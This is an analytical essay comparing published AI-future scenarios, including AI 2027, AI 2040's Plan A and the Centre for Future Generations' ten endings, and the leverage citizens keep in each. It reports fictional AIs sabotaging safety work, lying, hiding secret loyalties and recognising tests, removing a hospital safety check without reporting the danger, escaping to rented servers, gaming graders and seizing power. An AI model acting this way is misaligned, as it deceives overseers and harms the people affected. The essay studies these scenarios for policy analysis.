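Slow procurement gives citizens some protection in every scenario that depends on the army. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) found that American forces mostly use AI to help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. AI had greatly sped up airstrikes in Iran, but drones still needed a lot of help from pilots. Armies can be very slow to change. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

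Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove most of the barriers to military AI, though factories would still need substitutes for Chinese drone parts. In Davidson's example of an executive coup, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its army. Safeguards would then be weakest at the same time as soldiers became easier to replace.

Software is also spreading faster than robots. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) concludes that AI is now central to American warfighting, because Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven system. If software continues to spread faster, armies may be able to do without many analysts and staff officers well before they can do without infantry. Slow weapons procurement would do even less to stop an elected leader who wanted to automate a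 tax office or a police database.

Rival companies are another possible protection, since a plotter's AI would be less dangerous if others had AI just as good. Cotra noted in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. But she argues that the same gap could mean a vast difference in capability once AI greatly accelerated its own development. For illustration, a three-month lead would make one company's AI about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if capability on some measure doubled every year, but eight times as capable if it doubled every month.

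Governments could try to keep the companies evenly matched, but a closer race would leave each company less time for safety work. Cotra prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would check that they comply.

Her first rule would limit a company's head start, but rival companies and open sales would do little to restrain a head of state. He could demand AI without safeguards from every company at once, and Davidson thinks a few competing companies might have little power to refuse.

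## AI 2027: what the public does in a month-by-month forecast

Davidson and his co-authors explain how a small group could take power with AI, but they say little about what everyone else would be doing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story month by month, with invented figures for job losses, protests and approval ratings.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his co-authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, starting over several times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies. Their story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI does more and more of its research until an intelligence explosion occurs in 2027. In October of that year the story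 splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

### The public falls behind

In the AI 2027 scenario, junior programmers are struggling to find work at the end of 2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. People can still see roughly what the best AI does, because the company OpenBrain has released it. In January 2027 the company decides to keep its next model, Agent-2, for its own research. Only 200 of its staff, 50 officials, and some Chinese spies know what the model can do, and the spies steal it in February.

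The gap then widens quickly. The middle column shows how many times faster OpenBrain improves its methods than it would without AI:

| 2027 | Speed-up | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | Older models |
| March | 4 | Older models, though Agent-3 has automated programming inside OpenBrain |
| August | 25 | A cheaper version of Agent-3, on sale since July |
| September | 50 | The same, though OpenBrain now has Agent-4 |
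| October | 50 | A newspaper report that Agent-4 exists |

When a cheaper version of Agent-3 goes on sale, 10 percent of Americans consider an AI a close friend. But only 25 percent approve of OpenBrain, and 60 percent disapprove. The White House knows that AI is unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and then concentrates on beating China. People get some help because they are angry, but they gain no influence over how fast AI develops.

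Few people have lost their jobs by this point. In October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, and unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in a year. Most Americans could still strike, though nobody in the scenario does.

### The leak and the vote

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and sabotaging their work. They want to stop using it, but the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October, somebody leaks their memo to *The New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and researchers, and a fifth of Americans name AI the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

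The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to run OpenBrain jointly. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after intense protests by employees. It is odd that the protests work, because most of the employees stopped being useful to the research in June. Perhaps the White House fears they will leak more.

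The committee then votes on Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6 to 4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its members' own fears. If the same ten people vote in both endings, two of them vote differently. This is the clearest point at which the public affects the development of AI, and it does so by worrying two members of an unelected committee. The public is just as angry before the vote in the race ending, so even in the story its anger is not enough by itself.

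AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the scenario explains why people have so little chance to intervene. The public is already months behind what companies have internally, and a few months make a huge difference once AI automates AI research. At Agent-4's pace, hearing about a model two months late would put people more than eight years of ordinary progress behind.

Secrecy also excludes institutions that might act for the public. In February, OpenBrain regards the executive branch as practically the only body that can stop it, because Congress and the courts are slow, divided and poorly informed. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety are pushed out under new security rules, for fear that they will become whistleblowers. When the leak happens, the next federal election is thirteen months away.

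### Comfort before the end

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. China offers major concessions in November in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Most job losses come afterwards. In 2028, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, manages the shift to AI labor so well that people are happy to be replaced, and the politicians it advises are unusually generous to them. By 2029 most people either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a luxurious basic income. They trust the AI more with every week that passes without trouble. In mid-2030 the successor to the American and Chinese systems kills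 nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

Drago and Laine expect rulers to neglect people they no longer need, but in this ending people do very well for two years after losing control, partly because the AI still has reason to be careful. At first, people could probably switch it off, and displaced workers help build its robot factories. People still have some leverage but see no reason to use it. By the time they might want to, a robot army could easily defeat them.

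AI 2027 suggests that its story would be plausible even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That may be true of the committee, which already wants to believe that its AI is safe. It is much less plausible for the public, which disapproves of OpenBrain by more than two to one in July 2027 but contentedly gives up its jobs a year later. Money would help, but people who distrusted the company would probably distrust its gifts too.

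### A committee that mostly behaves well

In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and get it shut down. They replace it with AI whose reasoning people can read. Congress sends payments to some displaced workers. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to move most of five rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The enlarged committee has ten to twenty members, half executives and half officials, including the president.

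A few people in this new leadership fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back because they fear that their allies or the AI might betray them. They also know that a secret loyalty would be hard to hide in an AI whose reasoning people can read. The committee lets every member see the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can easily use the AI to plot.

The 2028 election gives the public another chance to influence AI development. In March, most voters want development to stop, but every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe. Committee members could secretly give one candidate superhuman campaign advice if they agreed on a favourite. They instead give both main parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because some members might otherwise go public. They also expect Congress, the courts and voters to react badly to a rigged election,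 so fear of the public still protects the contest between the parties.

The contest is less fair on the issue voters care about most. In May, OpenBrain releases a superhuman model with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. The vice president had been trailing badly, but by September he leads by five points, helped by a peace deal with China. His opponent wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. Most voters accept this, and he wins easily.

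Everyone has enough to live on by 2029, and AI companies are becoming the source of almost all government revenue. AI 2027 refers readers here to Drago's essay on the intelligence curse. Around 2030, huge protests in China lead to a bloodless coup and then elections. The protests succeed because the government's own AI sabotages attempts to suppress them. The AI systems on both sides of the Pacific had been planning this for years. Similar events follow in other countries.

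AI 2027 says in an appendix that the committee cannot hold so much power indefinitely alongside a working democracy. People would eventually realise how powerful it was and demand that it hand control to elected institutions. The committee would then have to agree or end democracy. Congress could do little if every AI system in the government, the economy and the army opposed it, but it might win if the committee's members disagreed. AI 2027 says the members would probably have settled this among themselves in 2028, so the public might learn only later whether it had lost.

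### How much luck the good ending needs

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should in the slowdown ending. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed. His team tried to write a good ending that did not rely on solving alignment during a delay of two or three months, but they could not find one that seemed realistic, because a longer delay required geopolitical assumptions they did not believe.

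The story depends on luck well before the committee votes. AI 2027 says it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 at all, in which case there would be no memo to leak and nothing new to anger the public. Kokotajlo has since admitted that the story has another flaw, because Agent-4 does not resist when people decide to shut it down. The story also requires enough committee members who do not want to rule the world.

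None of this shows that a good outcome is impossible. *AI 2027* assumes a very fast intelligence explosion and a rival two months behind, and any ending that keeps both assumptions will leave little time for safety. It has always presented the slowdown ending as a forecast and warned readers against treating it as a plan. In 2026, largely the same team published its recommendation, *AI 2040*. But even if every risk taken in the slowdown ending turns out well, citizens prosper because a small committee treats them well, and they have no dependable way to make it continue.

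### A takeover that nobody notices

The good ending would fail if one member of the committee already controlled the AI. Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, describes how this could happen. In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses his requests or records them. He tells a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the permissions he needs. His copies of Agent-3 then train the company's next model to be secretly loyal to him.

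The government sets up its Oversight Committee soon afterwards, but the AI already serves the chief executive. Rival companies test the AI for hidden loyalties in 2028 and find none, because it recognises the tests. It runs most social media algorithms or writes their code, and it quietly promotes good news about him. A politician close to him wins the presidency and appoints him as an adviser. The president and Congress stay in office, much like Vonnegut's president, who reads out what his staff hand him. People joke about the chief executive's power at first, then get used to it.

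In *AI 2027*, an insider who knows something is wrong can still alert the public. In Kastner's story, the employees who help do not know what they are helping with, so nobody can leak it. Citizens in that story still vote but no longer know who governs them. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over.

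A commenter on the LessWrong version of the story doubted that subtle manipulation could achieve so much. He guessed that it would multiply the odds of such a dictatorship by ten at most, and thought those odds were already very low. For instance, if the chance were 1 percent without a secret loyalty, it would rise to at most about 9 percent with one. He said he had little confidence in this guess because he did not know how easily social media could shift political power.

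Kastner thinks governments could prevent this kind of takeover more easily than misalignment. They would need to make companies more open early on, and to monitor everyone inside them, including the chief executive, before AI could hide its aims. Public pressure for such rules would have to succeed before there was a scandal to cite.

### Anger that produces a law

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, people get angry early enough to affect policy. OpenBrain leads two American rivals by only one month, so all three companies rush to sell access to their best models to bring in revenue and attract investment. In May and June 2027, the new models automate many remote jobs and unemployment jumps.

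A hospital network then asks one of these models, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medicine. The model removes a safety check to make the system faster, and four patients in intensive care die. Its maker discovers that Neuro-2 had identified the danger but did not report it. Protests break out in several states among people already angry about jobs and AI-linked suicides. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires AI companies to give their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for security tests. It also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

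Selling powerful AI has made the public aware of what it can do, so the public and the government are readier to act when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October. The president orders a test of Agent-4 by a rival's model, then has Agent-4 shut down. However, the race that led companies to sell powerful AI also gives them less time for safety.

Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, so public anger doesn't fully explain the better result. The public also has little say later on. Agent-4 has already escaped, and it gains control of weapons in several countries. American leaders accept a deal that gives Agent-4 and a Chinese system three quarters of space, and they keep that part secret. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and optimistic, but said similar things often happen in his team's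 exercises.

The hospital deaths also show a problem with writing forecasts as stories. Lifland told AXRP that if a dramatic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Yet it has about a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few such events. A visible disaster is one of the most likely ways for the public to gain influence, so the scenario may underestimate what people could do.

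### The forecast against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their first predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They had predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants in 2025 but that few people would use them, and both happened. Overall, the quantities they forecast were changing at about 65 percent of the predicted speed.

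They had also expected OpenBrain's rivals to be three to nine months behind it, but put the real gap between the leading American companies at no more than two months. This is closer to Veld's story, in which competition forces companies to release new models. A reader of the post estimated, partly by guessing, that customers now got the best coding models about a month after the companies had them. If he was right, the public would not be nearly as far behind as in *AI 2027*, unless a company kept its best model to itself.

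In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead say their biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI. They had expected it to rise, but the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They believe people pay much more attention to AI than they did a year earlier, and wonder whether they should have picked another measure. If the prediction was wrong, and not just the measure, the public may react even later than it does in the story.

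They had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. If China never merges them, American officials will find it harder to argue that they cannot risk slowing down.

The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Since then they have mostly forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026 Kokotajlo expected this in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s. By spring, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had made a similar change.

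That summer their forecasts became slightly shorter again. They judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, and calculated that at 75 percent it would reach the programming milestone in mid-2027. Halstead was more cautious and put the chance at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. All these dates assume that AI advances as fast as technically possible, without any delay that voters or protesters might cause, so they can't be used to judge how much influence the public will have.

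How long the intelligence explosion lasts may matter more to citizens than the year it begins. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence between March and December 2027, a period with no federal election. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected this step to take about a year and Lifland about two. Any two-year period includes a federal election, so on Lifland's estimate Americans would vote at least once during that time, though they might not know how close superintelligence was.

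## Two further dated scenarios and the part they give the public

Citizens have much more time to react in Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), published two months before he and Drago released *The Intelligence Curse*. In his story, AI has largely mastered programming by 2026, but robots cannot do most manual work until about 2034. Americans vote in two presidential elections between those dates but still lose nearly all their leverage.

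Laine assumes that by about 2027 engineers know how to control AI systems' goals. From 2028 AI does most AI research, but the work needs slow and expensive experiments, so no company suddenly gets far ahead of the others. The scenario involves no coup or AI rebellion.

### Office jobs without work

Firms in the story rarely sack people. In 2026 they nearly stop hiring programmers, which upsets a small group of young people who seldom vote. By the late 2020s many office workers attend a meeting, approve some AI decisions where a law or contract requires a person's approval, and spend the rest of the day chatting or looking at their phones. Some firms that try mass dismissals discover too late that they let go of someone with essential knowledge. Others face online mobs. Profits are rising anyway, so most managers keep their staff.

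They don't replace people who retire, though, and they quickly swap foreign contractors for AI because nobody at home objects. India and the Philippines lose their service exports, and young people everywhere struggle to find a first job.

In 2028 the European Union requires human involvement in many company and government tasks, and some American Democrats want the same. The shrewder supporters see this as a way to pay people without calling it welfare. These workers could still cause trouble by refusing to sign, but only because the law requires their signatures. Companies soon take shortcuts, and some firms run entirely by AI move to countries with fewer rules.

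Robots arrive later, with OpenAI delivering about fifteen thousand household robots in 2029 and factories worldwide shipping 40 million humanoids in 2033. By 2034 robots can in principle build houses, repair pipes and run farms. Two years later they can do the work of 3 billion people, close to the number who work today. So rich countries stop needing most of their office workers around 2030 and most of their manual workers around 2035. American security officials worry less about a devastating pandemic than they otherwise would, because the economy and the army could carry on without most of the population.

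### What voters get

American voters do gain something from the 2032 election. In the months before it, robots directly displace about a hundred thousand people. The Democrats offer retraining and more ceremonial jobs. The Republicans win narrowly and pass a law that bars robot companies from selling services directly to households. Local people can instead apply for a licence to sell them in a territory that usually has 30,000 to 150,000 residents. A man in Prescott, Arizona, might borrow from the government, buy ten plumbing robots and sell their services to his neighbours, while AI runs the business.

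This spreads ownership only slightly. A hypothetical territory of 100,000 people with 30 kinds of robot service and three owners for each would have 90 owners, fewer than one resident in a thousand. Well-connected families get most of the licences and lobby against newcomers. Marrying into such a family becomes one of the few ways to get ahead.

Elsewhere, people's fortunes depend heavily on who rules them:

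| Place | How most people live by the late 2030s | What influence they keep |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reasonably well, many without earning anything | Elections, and their leaders' sense of duty |
| European Union | On state payments, in return for ceremonial duties | Interest groups that fight over the payments |
| China | At a standard the Communist Party has promised to maintain | Almost none |
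| India, Brazil, Bangladesh | By working, because the state bans robots | Their labour |
| North Korea | Many starve, and the state sterilises nearly all the rest | None |

In Laine's scenario, the world's manufacturing output in 2040 is more than a thousand times what it was in 2025. Laine expects governments to struggle to spend more than 1 percent of their resources on people. If those resources had grown as much as manufacturing, that 1 percent would be more than ten times everything governments had in 2025. People could live comfortably on that share but would have no way to demand it.

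Voters can still get their way when it requires almost no sacrifice. In 2036, atrocities in Venezuela outrage the American public, and the president uses overwhelming technical superiority to remove the regime almost effortlessly, without raising taxes or risking soldiers' lives.

Laine told a reader that leaders' self-image protects people in this story more than anything else does. American leaders see themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders see themselves as guardians of a civilisation. He compared this with early British opposition to slavery, which the historian Christopher Brown traces more to Britons' pride in their own liberty than to concern for the enslaved. But pride may not last, and by the late 2030s in Laine's story the American elite's sense of duty is already fading. Another reader suggested that citizens ask for a constitutional guarantee now, while governments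 still have reason to grant one.

The story doesn't fully explain why Americans settle for so little. They keep their elections throughout, and by the late 2030s a generous income for everyone would cost the owners of robots very little. Laine suggests that AI-made entertainment becomes better at keeping people contented than at making them angry. That may be right, but the story depends heavily on it, because Alaskans fought hard in elections over a much smaller dividend.

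### Ten endings from nine questions

*The future of AI*, also known as *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, presents policymakers with ten endings and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, finished the content in April 2025.

Its researchers began with 25 factors that might shape AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. These include whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster, and whether a very powerful model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers, and the researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or unimportant to policymakers. For example, they removed 128 by ruling out an arms race in which AI cannot speed up its own development. They grouped what remained, consulted 20 outside experts, and ended with five scenarios,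 each split in two.

Those experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups. Agreement among these accounts is therefore not independent confirmation.

The method also limits the public's part. The Centre for Future Generations did not include job losses or a public backlash among its nine questions. It treated job losses mostly as a result of what AI can do, and a backlash as one possible cause of a treaty. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, although citizens might do rather well in them. The researchers did not think such futures unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy.

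### When progress stalls

In the Plateau scenario, companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. Investment dries up. Engineers get better at shrinking models, so by late 2026 capable ones run on phones and laptops without an internet connection. Volunteers adapt them to local languages and communities, and some governments run their own. Europe nearly catches up, partly by building on free models.

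People still have jobs in this future, and they can switch models if they dislike the one they have. In the better ending, the leading company's last huge training run disappoints in 2027 and AI shares collapse. Doctors, teachers and small firms then have years to learn what AI is good for.

In the worse ending, the training run succeeds. A rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and in December 2027 a research group breaks its protections against misuse. Criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, logistics firms and town governments. People protest in several capitals, but nobody can recall a model that thousands have already copied. Small businesses end up paying the large AI companies for protection.

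### When a few firms or states control AI

In the Big AI scenario, AI agents are more useful but still need people to guide them, as interns do. Five American companies dominate because they control the chips, data centres and software that everyone already uses. Citizens' leverage depends mainly on whether they have alternatives to these companies.

In one ending, a European company trains a competitive model, and the European Union insists that any model built with public money be free to download. When American companies threaten to leave Europe over its rules, only one leaves. In the other ending, Washington stops cloud companies from training large open-weight models, even abroad, and Europe has no good substitute. The American companies suspend their services there to get weaker regulation. People protest about jobs and corporate power, but office workers everywhere still depend on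 the companies' tools. The difference between the endings is close to Emerson's account of power, in which people become less dependent on someone when they can get the same thing elsewhere.

The Arms race scenario puts states in control. The United States builds a secret project with its three leading companies, and only 200 people know about it. When it becomes public, protesters demand transparency and some professors resign from research posts, but this has little effect. In one ending, China invades Taiwan. In the other, the two powers agree to limit military AI but cannot trust each other, so the European Union and several neutral countries supply inspectors. Europe then argues that it cannot inspect technology it does not understand, and wins the right to build its own advanced AI. Smaller countries gain leverage because both great powers need a go-between, but their citizens gain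 much less.

The public has the most influence in the Diplomacy scenario. In late 2027 an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its maker can stop it. People are alarmed enough that the American president asks companies to pause new releases. By early 2029, millions of people avoid AI and support businesses that promise human service.

In one ending, dozens of countries sign a treaty in 2031. Licensed companies pay a 25 percent tax, which the members share out according to population and need. A supermajority of members must agree before companies can build more capable models, so smaller countries get a say as well as money. In the other ending, public anger leads the United States and China to keep their strongest models from the public, but both go on developing them in secret and neither slows down much.

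In the Take-off scenario, AI improves itself so quickly that the jobs governments start retraining people for may go to AI within a year. By 2030 the leaders of many organisations simply approve what AI recommends. In one ending, people receive basic incomes and AI systems regularly consult them. In the other, AI systems assassinate dozens of leaders and build a successor that confines the surviving humans to comfortable enclaves. Citizens have no reliable way to choose between these endings.

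### Speed, ownership or slow institutions

In Laine's scenario, the public loses its leverage mainly because institutions protect the wrong things. Governments have more than ten years to act, but the laws they pass defend office jobs that involve less and less real work and small businesses that few people can own. Narrow ownership then makes the loss hard to undo. Better laws might still have met resistance, because firms that keep people in charge have higher costs, and neither the United States nor China dares to let the other build robots faster.

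The Centre's answer depends on the branch. In Big AI, ownership causes most of the damage, since the two endings begin with equally capable AI and differ in whether people have another supplier. In Take-off, speed matters most. In Diplomacy and Arms race, the reaction of institutions makes the difference, since both begin with the computing power used for training growing 3.25 times a year, but governments cooperate in one and compete in the other.

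These comparisons show what the writers believe, since they chose the outcomes. Still, Laine gives a good reason not to rely on slow AI progress alone. A slow transition gives citizens more elections, but an election helps them only if someone proposes to give them a lasting share.

### The scenarios at the end of 2026

The main weakness of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* is the long gap between AI that can do AI research and AI that can run a company. Laine's systems do brilliant research from 2028, but around 2030 they are still only about as good as people at long projects with unclear goals. One reader calculated that superintelligence should follow within a year of the research breakthrough. Laine replied that experiments would slow AI down, and that beyond a certain point people would hardly notice extra intelligence because other things would hold the economy back. If the reader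 is right, voters would never have most of the time they waste in Laine's scenario.

Robbins (2026) told a US House committee that shipments of humanoid robots had quintupled but reached only the low tens of thousands in 2025. If the figure was 20,000, shipments would have to multiply by about 2.6 every year to reach Laine's 40 million in 2033, which looks possible. But Chinese firms made roughly 90 percent of the robots shipped that year, whereas Laine expects the robot revolution to reach the United States slightly before China. If China stays ahead, its ruling party's promises may matter to far more people than American licensing laws.

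The Centre's Plateau scenario has matched events least well. In it, AI progress levels off by late 2026 as money and data run short, but neither the slowdown nor the shortages have happened. The AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 that AI was advancing only somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Progress could still stall later, but the stall would start from much more capable AI.

In Big AI, American companies keep their best models closed and Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027. That gap also looks doubtful, because at the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. People outside the United States therefore have more of an alternative than in the scenario, though it comes from companies that answer to the Chinese government.

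Even so, nobody can say the set as a whole has failed, because the Centre never said how likely any ending was. The lack of probabilities is the set's main weakness as a forecast. A minister who rules out Plateau has no guidance on whether to prepare next for Big AI, an arms race or a treaty.

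## AI 2040: a plan meant to keep power spread

The Centre for Future Generations described ten endings without choosing one, whereas AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues for a single course of action, called Plan A. It was published in July 2026 by largely the same team as *AI 2027*. The team does not expect governments to follow the plan, so the American president who makes the right decision in the story is not a forecast. The later events, including the job losses, growth rates and payments to citizens, are forecasts of what would happen if governments did follow it.

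Scott Alexander, who contributed writing to both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices because the story requires it. Other countries behave as they plausibly would, including by trying to cheat. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his survey of the responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that many readers found it hard to separate the hopes from the forecasts.

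The team wrote the plan because it fears both AI takeover and what other people might do with AI. Even if companies aligned their AI, a tiny group would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months and could use it to take over the world. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said he was not optimistic. He and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together, those figures imply a roughly 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

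### An agreement in 2029

In the scenario, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so Americans vote in five more federal elections before that year. It mainly protects the vote, by giving elected governments time to respond. It also removes the argument that leaders used against the public in *AI 2027*, when they refused to slow down because China was two months behind.

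Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Under the agreement, only licensed customers can buy the chips. Both countries trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that inspectors from both countries can audit. AI 2040 estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of chips, and that a government that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Each country still regulates its own companies, so citizens would pressure their own government rather than a world regulator.

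Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will be doing all AI research by the end of 2028, only weeks after the election in which voters are supposed to demand a plan.

### Public research and many suppliers

AI companies would have to publish how they train their models and what they are doing in their research clusters, though customers' conversations would stay private. This would protect protest and the vote, which depend on people knowing what is happening. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 only because someone leaks a memo. Under Plan A, outsiders could check what values a company was giving its AI, which would also make it harder for a chief executive to plant a secret loyalty in it.

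Publication also lets dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, which protects people's leverage as customers. Kokotajlo compares the result to food with ingredient labels, because there are many similar products and buyers can see what is in them.

Kokotajlo would also prefer AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last. Outsiders would then have strong AI before the companies could use it to race ahead in secret. But most workers would lose their bargaining power sooner, so he is accepting that loss to protect people from a worse concentration of power.

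A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted the opposite policy: criminal penalties for spreading new AI research, because shared discoveries have driven much of the field's progress. The reply was that such a ban might help slow AI but would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

### Destroying each other's data centres

If the agreement collapsed in the mid-2030s, both countries would have perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as they started with, and could race much faster. Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He thinks it could make matters much worse in the eyes of someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and expects no explosion without the plan, but would matter little to someone who already puts the risk at 99 percent. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review,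 replies that researchers would also know more about alignment by then, which would make a fast race less dangerous.

The team's own answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Each side could destroy the other's computing capacity, and the data centres built since the agreement would be lost if it collapsed. This is meant to make progress reversible, so it protects citizens from lock-in more than it protects any particular channel of leverage. If the computing capacity were destroyed, citizens might also regain some leverage as workers, since an economy that lost most of its AI would need people again.

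Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, considers this an improvement on other proposals for a pause. Between two and five actors could stop AI for everyone, but none could cut off its opponents while exempting itself. But all of these actors would be governments or similarly powerful bodies. Some writers have proposed giving citizens their own switch over automated assets, which Plan A does not include.

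### A pause, then a handover

In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause AI development once AI matches the best human experts at almost everything. The AI works on alignment inside guarded data centres, where systems from other companies and countries monitor it and refer anything suspicious to people. Because people can still switch it off, voters can change course through their governments, and the monitors can refuse to approve something dangerous. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

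Around 2040, governments hand what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer to AI they are confident is aligned. The American president and China's leader still make everyday policy, but AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. This refusal substitutes for the leverage citizens have through soldiers and officials who might disobey. Superintelligence comes only after this handover, and Alexander would be content for the AI to wait until 2100 if necessary.

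How well the substitute works depends on the AI's values. Alexander expects that each country would probably choose its own systems' values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. An autocratic government could therefore build AI that protects the autocracy from its citizens as reliably as it protects the missiles. Discussing AI companies' plans in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz says that every alternative he knows of to letting AI take charge is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

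### The other plans

The team contrasts Plan A with four other ways the United States could respond:

| Plan | What happens | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together | Two governments and dozens of companies, then aligned AI |
| B | The US sabotages rival projects to buy time | The American government and its AI companies |
| C | The leaders spend their head start on safety | A few companies, perhaps with officials |
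| D | Everyone races | The winner, or its AI |
| S | Governments shut down AI development | The governments that enforce the ban |

Plan C leaves the public very little time to respond. As Alexander describes it in *Against SURA* (2026), safety-minded companies pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, perhaps two months or six, and then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. He defends this as a backup if no global pause is possible, but a handful of executives would make the decision between elections.

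Plan S would do more than Plan A to keep people economically necessary, because most of them would keep their jobs. Kokotajlo's team considers it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A, but they still prefer Plan A. They expect a complete ban to be less stable because people would see little of the new wealth and a secret project would gain more from cheating. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that slowing AI progress tenfold would probably require intrusive surveillance.

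One commenter suggested a compromise that would tightly limit the supply of chips but let research methods improve, and guessed that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Fewer chips would also mean fewer machine workers, so people might keep their leverage as workers for longer than under Plan A.

### Would governments agree?

Many critics say the United States or China would never sign. One of them, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality in AI but not an agreement that preserves an American lead. The limits on robots would be especially hard to settle. A limit per person would reduce China's advantage, and the United States would not accept one based on how many robots each country already had. Another critic could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, as happens in the scenario. So voters' leverage could well be an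 obstacle to the plan.

The team replies that China is behind, so a guaranteed tie would be an improvement for it, and that Chinese leaders also fear social upheaval. Neither side would have to trust the other if each could inspect the other. Kokotajlo points to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. Mowshowitz adds that what is politically possible can change suddenly. In January 2020 he did not foresee the American government's huge unemployment payments a few months later, though he thinks he should have.

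These replies show that agreement is possible, and a 5 to 20 percent estimate requires only that. But the two wartime allies were already under attack from a common enemy. Many of Plan A's critics doubt that superintelligence is coming at all, so they see no comparable threat.

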